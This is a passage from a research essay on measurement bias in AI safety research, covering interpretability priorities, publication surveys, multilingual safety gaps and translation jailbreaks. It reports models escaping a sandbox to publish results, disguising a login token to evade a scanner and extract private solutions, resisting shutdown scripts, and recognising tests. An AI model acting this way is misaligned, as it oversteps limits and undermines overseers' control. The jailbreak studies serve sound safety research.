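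A year later Lindsey's team also shifted its priorities, and it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). He justifies this more by urgency than by scores. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may catch less. Anthropic also has to explain incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support some of the company's monitors, although the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main defence.

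Supporters see two teams that changed course when the evidence changed. Nanda and colleagues add that basic science attracts more researchers than its value warrants, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. Rough headcounts are consistent with this. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, estimated that 30 to 60 full-time people worked on pragmatic interpretability, and its *Reverse engineering* page put that older programme at 100 to 200. These estimates predate Anthropic's announcement, and they don't establish whether either group was too large.

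Some critics see this approach as a retreat. One commenter on Nanda's post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. He felt that across the field "everyone sure seems to have given up", though he conceded that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than much of the work he had in mind. Another commenter answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. Asked whether they are giving up, Nanda and colleagues say that in a strictly technical sense they are, but that safety never required complete reverse-engineering.

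A second criticism is that a proxy will slowly replace the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, endorses the new approach but finds this danger throughout it. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that responds only to open admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly but miss every strategic lie. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is harsher. It argues that a field can't keep one scoreboard for understanding and another for useful results because "the metric one eats the other". It also warns that tools which put a model's internal activity into words can report thoughts the model never had.

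The ambitious programme may also have been in better shape than it looked. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence that networks are tangled. One neuron reacted to both cats' faces and the front ends of cars, and almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, made sense on their own. Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they run out of neurons. Cammarata instead blames weak tools and ordinary flaws in the model's design. He finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the model has later design improvements but the same size and training data. testingthewaters (2026) replied, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that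 how hard networks seem to interpret depends on the data researchers choose. If so, finding tidy neurons on ordinary inputs may reveal little about the strange inputs on which models surprise people.

The streetlight charge doesn't fit Lindsey's team very well. Detecting a thought that a model never wrote down is urgent, but it isn't easy to check, because there is no record to compare the answer with. Nanda and colleagues also describe Lindsey as wary of relying on objective tasks before the final stage of a project. The charge fits Nanda's team better, since the team did move towards problems where it could measure progress. But it moved because it had learned so little from its earlier measurements, and it still wants part of the field to pursue basic science. The risk is that if every large team reasons the same way, few people will be left to find out whether Cammarata is right.

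### Handing scored problems to AI systems

AI agents give researchers another reason to look for problems where results can be scored. An agent can try far more ideas than a person can, but it needs some way to tell which ones worked. A modest measure may therefore be much more useful now than when people had to do all the searching.

Anthropic's search for jailbreaks is a recent example. The company pays outsiders who find them, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of having an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all of those people combined by January 2027. The targets were classifiers, the programs that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September,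 and met the goal on 6 October. Finding jailbreaks is a narrow part of safety research, and it suits automation unusually well because an attack either gets through or doesn't. Even so, Anthropic planned to judge success with a written report on whose findings were more substantial, not by counting them.

In the speedrun, the OpenAI model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest rules asked for a public entry, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to keep it off the open internet, then published its results there. On another problem, a model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions and tried to extract them from the evaluation system. When a scanner blocked it, the model split up and disguised a login token to get past. An agent doing alignment research might take similar shortcuts,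 and its employers would then have to check the research as well as the score.

Critics reply that automation will widen the gap between problems with a score and problems without one. In the earlier example of English and Hausa testing, an English result took 2 weeks and a Hausa result took 10. If agents cut the human time for the English result to one working day, the ratio rises from 5 to 50, and so does the advantage in publications.

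For a while the extra English work is also the better use of people's time. At one result a day, each English result has to prevent only 0.16 units of harm to match the Hausa researcher's 0.8 units a week. But agents will use up the valuable English problems sooner. Once a typical new result prevents less than 0.16 units, people should move to Hausa, but they can't see that this has happened from a system that gives every result equal credit.

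Automation could help neglected areas if it frees people to work on them, or hurt them if it draws people to the areas where it produces the most output. It would help most if agents could create good measures where none exist. The evidence on that is discouraging so far. Models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

### The weight on transfer

Geneticists could rely on fruit flies because flies and people inherited the same biological machinery. Alignment researchers have no comparable guarantee that findings from chats will hold for agents, or that findings from this year's models will hold for next year's. The early evidence is mixed. OpenAI researchers found that old public chats predicted how often models misbehaved in private use two to three years later. The predictions were worst where use had changed most, especially for technical and agentic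 misbehaviour. Lindsey's team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, Nanda's team suspected that conflicting instructions were confusing the model. The team told it that shutdown took absolute priority, and it always complied. That result was sound for Gemini, but the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

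Transfer is a matter of degree, so researchers can measure it. In an invented example, new training cuts harmful replies from 20% to 2% in English and from 30% to 21% in Hausa. Those are reductions of 90% and 30%, so a third of the proportional improvement carried over to Hausa. If that share were close to zero across many fixes, the fruit-fly argument would fail for Hausa, however much the English scores improved. The argument could also fail if the models that did best in short tests were often among the worst on long tasks, because a developer who chose between them on the short scores would choose badly.

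The case for working where results can be checked would be weakened most if each new model scored better on the tests while serious incidents in comparable use became no rarer. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows how that could happen. More tests of the same kind would only give the next model more practice at recognising them.

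## Whether measurement cost, money or ideas of harm explain the pattern

Anthropic's red teaming with biosecurity experts and METR's timed tasks were both expensive, which counts against the idea that researchers choose tests because they are cheap. A third view is that companies and researchers pay for difficult tests when they care about the answer. On this view, safety tests lean towards English chats because most researchers and the most valuable customers use English, and because the people who set priorities treat some harms as catastrophes and others as side issues. The cost of measurement would then be a minor cause of the neglect of other languages and harms, or an excuse for it.

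The explanations overlap, because whether someone runs a test depends on what they expect to gain from it as well as on its cost. A researcher who thought harm to Hausa speakers didn't matter would skip a test in Hausa even if it took only an afternoon. Making the test cheaper would change only what a researcher does who cares about that harm but can't pay native speakers.

### What safety researchers publish

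The largest count of published safety research supports part of the third view. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. A first pass sorted every paper by its title and abstract, and a longer second pass re-examined 8,374 candidates. The final count was 2,182 safety papers, on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and 4,226 ethics papers, on harms to people and groups such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers.

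The two groups rely on very different evidence. A paper can count in several rows of this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Model internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Interpretability, red teaming and alignment training made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts, and the safety share barely changed as the field grew. Eight safety papers mentioned race, six of them only in passing, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

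Silva and Oduro explain this with the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Caribbean theorist who argues that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all of humanity. They argue that in AI safety, harm that could reach this figure counts as catastrophe, while harm to Black people counts as bias. They set out three expectations and the results that would contradict each, and all three held. Their most telling examples are several papers which found that two safety measures, toxic-language filters and alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, yet presented the problem as one of ethics. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

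The effort of measurement could explain some of the differences in the table, since recruiting people or auditing a company takes more work than running a benchmark. Papers that name Black communities use these labor-intensive kinds of evidence fairly often, with 21% drawing on participants and 19% on deployed systems. But effort doesn't explain well why race is absent from ordinary text tests. Silva and Oduro found 91 safety papers that evaluate harm and trustworthiness, a category that includes biased outputs, and none treated race as a substantial topic. A team that already runs an English test could add prompts about race with far less work than it would need to start a test in Hausa.

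Another of their results casts some doubt on the idea that beliefs about harm steer the field. Scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and control (keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned) accounted for 28 papers, or 1.3% of the total. If fear of catastrophe decided what researchers worked on, these subjects should be common. Interpretability and red teaming, by contrast, let researchers get results from models they already have. However, the count excludes preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk may appear.

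### How much depends on the definition of safety

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one in AI companies' own risk frameworks. They told the classifier to put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They acknowledge that this rule creates part of the separation they found, so they also examined how often safety papers mention race, which words abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers appear. The first measure still depends on the definition, because most papers about race had already been classified as ethics. Where the papers appear doesn't depend on it, and three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

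Other definitions of safety give very different results. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller included robustness and several related subjects. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's first pass classified only 27% as safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers under a broad definition and found that the most common risk was noise and outliers in data, an engineering problem that people can work on without a theory of catastrophe.

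Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety. Under that definition, the 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination that Silva and Oduro classed as ethics would be safety research, and much of the gap would be a division between two groups of researchers rather than a gap in knowledge. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini also explain that the label matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. The label's effect is visible in company frameworks. Silva and Oduro report that most require action over weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but only a few, such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, mention discrimination.

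The classification also has weaknesses. If researchers tested a system on 20 people but left this out of the abstract, the paper counts as having no human evidence. When a second language model repeated part of the classification, the two models agreed well on whether an abstract mentioned social harm (a kappa of 0.70) but less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep a paper (0.46). One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and agreed with the original labels in 96. Most importantly, Silva and Oduro didn't estimate what any test would have cost, so their data can't show that ideas of harm matter more than cost.

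### What companies study and leave out

Comparing companies with universities, which don't sell chatbots, is a more direct way to look for the influence of money. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares them using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, including 1,178 on safety and reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

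Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight high-stakes subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found these subjects in 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of all the universities', whether or not the papers were about safety. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The data ended a month before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

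Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives first. A company that studies how its product harms people may lose customers or produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. They also blame a philosophy of existential risk in which danger comes from the model itself rather than from the product and how people use it. The third cause they give is closed data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their systems.

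The comparison gives the commercial explanation modest support. If the profit motive were the main obstacle, universities should do far more of this work, but the overall difference is only two percentage points. The differences by subject are more informative. Universities produced about 2.3 papers on generative AI for each company paper, but on misinformation they produced 6.6 (53 against 8). On accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, universities produced 28 papers and companies 24, so the subject made up about twice as large a share of company research as of university research. Customers notice wrong answers and may leave because of them, but the people harmed by misinformation may not be customers.

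Closed data makes it harder to separate the effect of money from that of measurement cost. A company may keep its logs private for commercial reasons, which makes measurement very difficult for university researchers. The small difference between companies and universities could therefore arise because companies have little reason to publish and universities, which do have a reason, lack the data.

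Neither study tests whether coverage depends on where researchers live. Strauss and colleagues included only American universities, and Silva and Oduro coded the papers' topics and methods but not their authors' countries.

### Scores that rise as models improve

Commercial interest can also affect which tests a company prefers to report. A safety score that rises whenever a model becomes more capable is attractive because the company gets the improvement without doing separate safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines safetywashing as presenting better capabilities as progress on safety, and measures how easily it could happen.

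Ren and colleagues combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated the rank correlation between this score and various safety benchmarks. A rank correlation is 100% when two tests put the models in the same order and zero when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test then commonly used to measure alignment, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. MT-Bench's correlation with the capability score was higher than the average correlation between capability tests, which was 67.5%.

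If scores on a safety test correlate highly with capability, a rising score is weak evidence of separate work on safety. The correlation doesn't prove that the test is useless, since more capable models may really be safer in some respects. In a newer example, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that across 53 models, the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

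Newer tests for agents have other faults. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The paper also adjusted three agent-safety scores for general knowledge and found no remaining link with how well the models completed agent tasks, so those scores were not simply measuring skill at such tasks.

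Desai and colleagues' rules for choosing benchmarks are also some of the clearest evidence that ease of measurement shapes coverage. They left out tests with items that weren't in English or Latin characters so that they could include more models. They also left out tests that needed human graders, so that they could automate the scoring, and multi-turn tests, to save computing. These rules limited the study to English and single-turn chats for convenience, though its interest in validity had nothing to do with either.

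### Why biologists ignore many genes

Paper counts can't show what would happen if a neglected subject became easier to study. Biologists have better evidence, because they can compare the amount of research on each of more than 19,000 human genes with the features that make a gene easy to study.

In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues gathered 430 physical, chemical and biological features for each of 12,948 genes. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes, used it to predict the number of publications on each remaining gene, and repeated this at least 400 times with different splits. The rank correlation between predicted and actual publications was 0.64, and 15 features were enough to reach 0.61. The 15 included the gene's length, the amount of its product in tissues and whether its protein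 mixes with water, all of which biologists suspected affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional methods. When the model also included the number of publications on related genes in laboratory animals and other organisms, the correlation rose to 0.87.

Medical importance added little to predictions of a gene's funding. Similar models' predictions of how much the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene had a correlation of 0.70 with actual spending. Adding 3,176 features describing known links to disease raised this only to 0.73, and the disease links alone gave 0.43. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to show genetic signs of importance, but they received 13 times the average attention.

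These results come from predictions rather than experiments, and some of the features don't separate convenience from importance. A gene that causes obvious damage when it mutates is easier to study, but it may also matter more to health. Still, the funding results are hard to explain if agencies mainly follow the known burden of disease.

Neglect may not end once research becomes easy. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011) found that a link between a gene and a disease wasn't always enough to attract researchers, but that their reluctance "diminishes greatly as research tools become available". But seven years later, Stoeger and colleagues reported that more than a quarter of genes had never been the subject of a full publication, even though data that could guide experiments already existed for 83% of those. The 16% of genes that researchers had described by 1991 still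 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* examines when researchers drop these genes. Experiments that scan thousands of genes at once often pick out understudied ones, so the first measurement has already been made at almost no extra cost. But researchers tend to abandon these genes when they summarise and write up their results, and later studies don't return to them. In alignment, a company might similarly run an automatic test in 50 languages and investigate only the English failures.

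### An experiment on the streetlight effect

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that people can search too narrowly even when every option costs the same to try. In the paper's model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two rounds. After the first round, everyone learns the value of the chosen projects and can switch to the best one.

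One of their numerical examples has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Trying an unknown project instead yields 3.6 on average, so a person who explores gives up 2.4 in the first round. That person also gains a 20% chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second round, which is worth 1.8 to them. Exploring therefore leaves them worse off on average. But all five people could switch to the better project, so the chance of finding it is worth 9 to the group.

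This information, though true, makes everyone worse off, because they all take the known, decent project twice and earn 12. Without it, they would have spread out in the first round and earned 3.6 on average, then earned about 11 from the best project they found, for a total of about 14.6.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this online with 180 participants, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. Showing participants the location of a ruby, the gem of middling value, reduced the share of unknown mountains they explored by 39 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of finding a diamond, when there was one, by 56 percentage points. Group earnings fell by about 5%. The effect on exploration was weaker when only the first three people to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, and disappeared when only the first person could.

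They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. By 1982, scientists had a moderately promising candidate gene for Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol, but they didn't find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early leads on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, were all weak, so researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

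Hoelzemann and colleagues compared 4,760 diseases by the best lead each had before 2000. Diseases whose best lead was moderate were 10.5 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads, and breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, the differences were 16.5 points and 2.5 years. (The paper's abstract gives 16 points without limiting the figure to this quarter.) They found no clear effect in the quarter with the most researchers.

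To check cause and effect, Hoelzemann and colleagues looked at human genes with a counterpart in mice. These genes are cheaper to study, and scientists reached them 2.6 years earlier on average. The researchers argue that luck largely determines whether such a gene turns out to be a moderate lead for a particular disease. They used this variation to estimate the effect of an early moderate lead, and again found less exploration and fewer breakthroughs. The estimated fall in breakthroughs was 60 points, but that comparison group included diseases with a breakthrough before 2000, so the figure isn't comparable with the 10.5 points. A disease with many moderate genes may also have fewer excellent ones to find, but among diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, a moderate early lead was still associated with a longer wait.

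In alignment, the ruby could be an English benchmark that reliably leads to publishable papers. A researcher who tries testing models in long Hausa conversations bears the risk, while everyone else can use whatever turns out to work. This pattern doesn't require greed or indifference to Hausa speakers, and it could persist even if both kinds of test cost the same. The share of safety abstracts that mention harm to people stayed near 11% while the number of papers rose 38-fold, although competition might be expected to push people towards new subjects as the field grows. One reason may be that researchers are still rewarded for coming second. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects in science receive about 79% as many citations as the projects that came first.

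The analogy is weakest on rewards. The players saw immediately what each gem was worth, and geneticists can eventually confirm that a gene causes a disease. But an alignment researcher who explores a neglected area may find something important without anyone being able to tell.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations make different predictions about a neglected area such as safety in Hausa:

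| Main cause of neglect | The area becomes cheaper to measure | The area becomes more profitable | Neither changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement cost | Coverage rises, even without new customers | Little change unless the money pays for better tools | Neglect continues, even if people come to see the harm as serious |
| Commercial interest | Little change | Coverage rises, even if tests stay expensive | Neglect continues |
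| Ideas of harm | Little change, because researchers use the savings elsewhere | Companies test for what customers notice and ignore other harms | Coverage rises only if people change their minds about which harms count |

The genetic research supports the prediction that coverage rises when measurement gets cheaper, but the rise comes after long delays, and some genes stay neglected. None of the AI studies changed the cost or profitability of testing an area while holding other factors constant, so their evidence consists of rough comparisons.

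Racial bias in English text became easier to test for between 2020 and 2025, as language models took over more of the work of writing and grading tests. Silva and Oduro count roughly 79 race-focused papers on generative models, 76 of which present the harm as a matter of ethics. The yearly number rose from one in 2020 to 37 in 2025. This growth fits the measurement cost explanation, although AI research as a whole was also growing quickly. Safety researchers did little of this work, which fits the explanation based on ideas of harm, though the low count is partly due to how the study defines safety.

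The evidence that profit explains the pattern is weaker. Companies focus relatively heavily on accuracy, which fits the commercial explanation, but Strauss and colleagues' keyword counts don't show whether that focus grew as accurate answers became more valuable.

OpenAI's tests for sycophancy come closest to a case where neither the difficulty of measurement nor profit changed much. The method already existed, but the company added such tests to its launch process only after the GPT-4o update failed publicly. It may have changed its mind about which harms matter, or learned that sycophancy was bad for business.

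## Whether safety tested in English holds in other languages

Language is a good case for comparing the three explanations because researchers can count which languages safety tests include, and can put the same request to a model in several languages and compare the replies.

### A literature mostly about English

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) gathered nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety". They discarded the 28% that were about something else and recorded which languages the others studied. Papers on English alone outnumbered all the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as much research as English. Most other languages appeared only in papers that covered many languages. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in one paper, which covered about 30. Every paper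 that studied another language named it, but 50.6% of the English-only papers did not mention that they studied English.

Yong and colleagues surveyed only venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), because they expected the widest range of languages there. General machine-learning conferences may therefore favor English even more. But the keyword filter could make the imbalance look larger than it is, since a paper on hate speech in Hausa may never use the word "safety". *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a review that found a similar imbalance, with 113 of 144 safety datasets entirely in English.

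The difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the neglect of Chinese very well. Qualified speakers are plentiful, and Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that their automated judge agreed with a native speaker about as well in Chinese as in English. Professional rewards may matter more. In the ACL survey, papers on a single language other than English were 46% more likely than English-only papers to appear at a workshop, which usually carries less prestige than a main conference.

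Developers may sell a model in a language without testing its safety in that language. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty of the models had broad multilingual support, but only five reports described safety training and red teaming in several languages. Some companies may have done such work without reporting it.

Cost is a more plausible obstacle for languages such as Hausa, but hourly pay is only part of it. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports that one project paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour to adapt prompts into 28 languages. Those rates are no more than about what METR pays for its timed tasks. Organising the work is harder. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions.

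Mustafa and Wu also found that only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 tests of general ability. The difference seems to show that researchers can overcome the cost when they want to, but Mustafa and Wu included the ability tests as examples of method, so the share among such tests in general could be different.

### What an average over languages hides

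Even a test in many languages can conceal a failure if the developer reports only the average. Yong and colleagues illustrate this with harmlessness scores for four early chat models, all long out of date. Higher scores are better:

| Model | English | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
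| Vicuna | 94.0 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

Vicuna looks mediocre on average, but it was safe in English and dangerous in Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers. Which model ranks first also depends on the summary used, since ChatGPT had the best average but PaLM-2 had the best worst case.

Llama-2's average covers only eight languages because the model had no scores in Arabic or Bengali. Leaving out Vicuna's scores in those two languages as well raises its average from 69.3 to 78.9, above Llama-2's. A developer can therefore raise a model's average by not testing it in the languages where it does worst.

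### Why a refusal may not carry over

Models learn many languages from web text, then learn to refuse harmful requests by training on far fewer examples, mostly in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, in 12 European languages. For the ordinary release of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the rate was 0.6% in English and 34.6% in Latvian.

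A lack of examples matters less if the model recognises a harmful request in any language, but it may not. Words in rarer languages often break up into many short tokens, so the model may represent the request's meaning only weakly and fail to connect it with the requests it learned to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instead puts the fault in what the model does with a request. Yoon and colleagues cite related evidence that the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing is the same across languages. If so, developers may need to strengthen an existing link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, rather than teach refusal from scratch in each language.

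Translated test items can also miss local harms altogether. A Taiwanese scam message, for example, may tell the reader to go to a cash machine to cancel an instalment plan. In *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 prompts around local scams, slurs, rumours and political insults, half of them harmless lookalikes. They compared a general safety classifier with their own, which they had built on a model trained on Taiwanese text. Theirs scored 0.17 higher overall on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed harms and false alarms, and 0.66 higher on scams. The same team chose the categories, trained the classifier and wrote the test, which probably inflates the difference. Still, a general classifier can miss local harms even in Mandarin, which has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of data.

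Translation software can also change a dangerous test item. Mustafa and Wu describe a Chinese–English benchmark whose developers found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered other items. The developers switched to another translator, but still dropped a category of sensitive topics because the correct answers differed between the two languages.

Finally, an automated grader may be unable to judge replies in the language being tested. On a Singaporean benchmark, the safety classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.9% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but 2.3% on Tamil. A developer who relied on it would learn almost nothing about a model's safety in Tamil. The problem is milder in Hausa, where one jailbreak benchmark's automated judge agreed with people on 69.4% of replies.

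### How much safety does carry over

Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on transfer. They began with two versions of Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. They then trained each model on preference pairs in which the better answer to a harmful request was always a refusal. One training set was in English only. Another had the same number of pairs in each of 12 languages. The larger model's attack success rates were:

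| Test language | Before training | 2,889 English pairs | 34,668 pairs in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.05% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.9% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

Training in English cut attack success by 99.9% in English and by 73% in Slovenian, the worst case, so most of the improvement carried over. Krasnodębska and colleagues still conclude that English training is insufficient, and they are right for Slovenian speakers, since one in five harmful requests still worked.

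Transfer was also stronger from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. When the smaller model was trained only in English, attack success in Latvian ended at 6.2%, but when it was trained only in Latvian, attack success in English ended at 35%. Transfer was greater between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

The experiment probably overstates how well safety training would transfer across languages in a model that has never learned to refuse. Both models had been through safety training that was later disabled, so the English pairs may have partly restored old behaviour. The advantage of training in 12 languages is also uncertain, because that set was 12 times as large as the English one. In the smaller model, English training did slightly better on average than the 12-language set, at 2.5% against 3.5%, but it reduced the share of replies in the user's own language by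 almost 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

Other methods aim to improve transfer directly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including one that edits a small set of safety-related weights and another that copies layers from a safety-trained model into a model specialised in a low-resource language. Both methods reduced harmful answers without much loss of general ability. But in another study in the review, teaching a safe model a new language with harmless text weakened its refusals.

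Models differ widely in how much of their English safety carries over to other languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that attacks on GPT-4o Mini succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while the success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash was about the same in both. Aya 101 looked 35 percentage points safer in Yoruba than in English, but it had understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts.

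Newer models still show safety gaps between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026), which compares prompts written in African languages with their English translations, reports that models with stronger English safety often have larger gaps. Speakers of African languages may still be safer with those models. For example, a model that is safe 95% of the time in English and 75% in Hausa has twice the gap of one that is safe 70% of the time in English and 60% in Hausa, but it is safer in both languages. *AfriGuard* also provides a little direct evidence that cost limits measurement. It restricted part of its evaluation to selected models because grading by people and language models was expensive.

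### Translation attacks from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, researchers found that they could often get past GPT-4's refusals just by translating a harmful request. The success rate was 79% for low-resource languages and under 15% for high-resource ones, according to the review by Lemofouet and colleagues. MultiJail, a benchmark for this problem from the same year, has 315 English prompts that people translated into nine other languages. Models gave harmful answers about three times as often in its low-resource languages as in its high-resource ones.

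By 2026 that gap had largely closed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated MultiJail with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026 and collected 81,900 replies. Every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese at a rate within one percentage point of its rate in the high-resource languages. Several models were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages.

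*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) reports a similar result for single messages with older models, and then tests longer conversations. The study machine-translated 47 MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with 83% in Swahili for a 2023 model. But part of the drop may reflect milder prompts, because the highest rates in the original MultiJail study came from requests with an added instruction to misbehave.

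For the longer test they took 55 conversations from an English collection, translated them and sent each message in order, whatever the model replied. Native speakers then held live conversations with three of the models and adapted to the answers. The table gives the share of conversations that produced harmful content:

| Language | Fixed script, safest to least safe model | Fixed script, average | Live conversation, average |
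|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7–83.6% | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0–78.2% | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 41.8–70.9% | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| isiXhosa | 21.8–58.2% | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| isiZulu | 21.8–58.2% | 49.1% | 61.7% |

The attacks worked in roughly 42% to 71% of cases in Swahili, and more often in English. These rates don't estimate how often a typical harmful conversation would succeed, because all the conversations had already succeeded against a model in English, and only about a tenth of the collection passed the filter for translation quality.

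Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower attack success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to bad translation rather than better safety. The nonsensical and irrelevant replies in those languages support this explanation. They also say that the higher rates in live conversations confirm it, but this is less convincing because the rate rose by 12 to 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu and by 15 points in English, which needed no translation. People may succeed more often than a fixed script because they can adapt to a model's replies. The live samples were also small, and one isiZulu speaker succeeded 29% of the time while another succeeded 79%.

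### Whether companies fixed what they could benchmark

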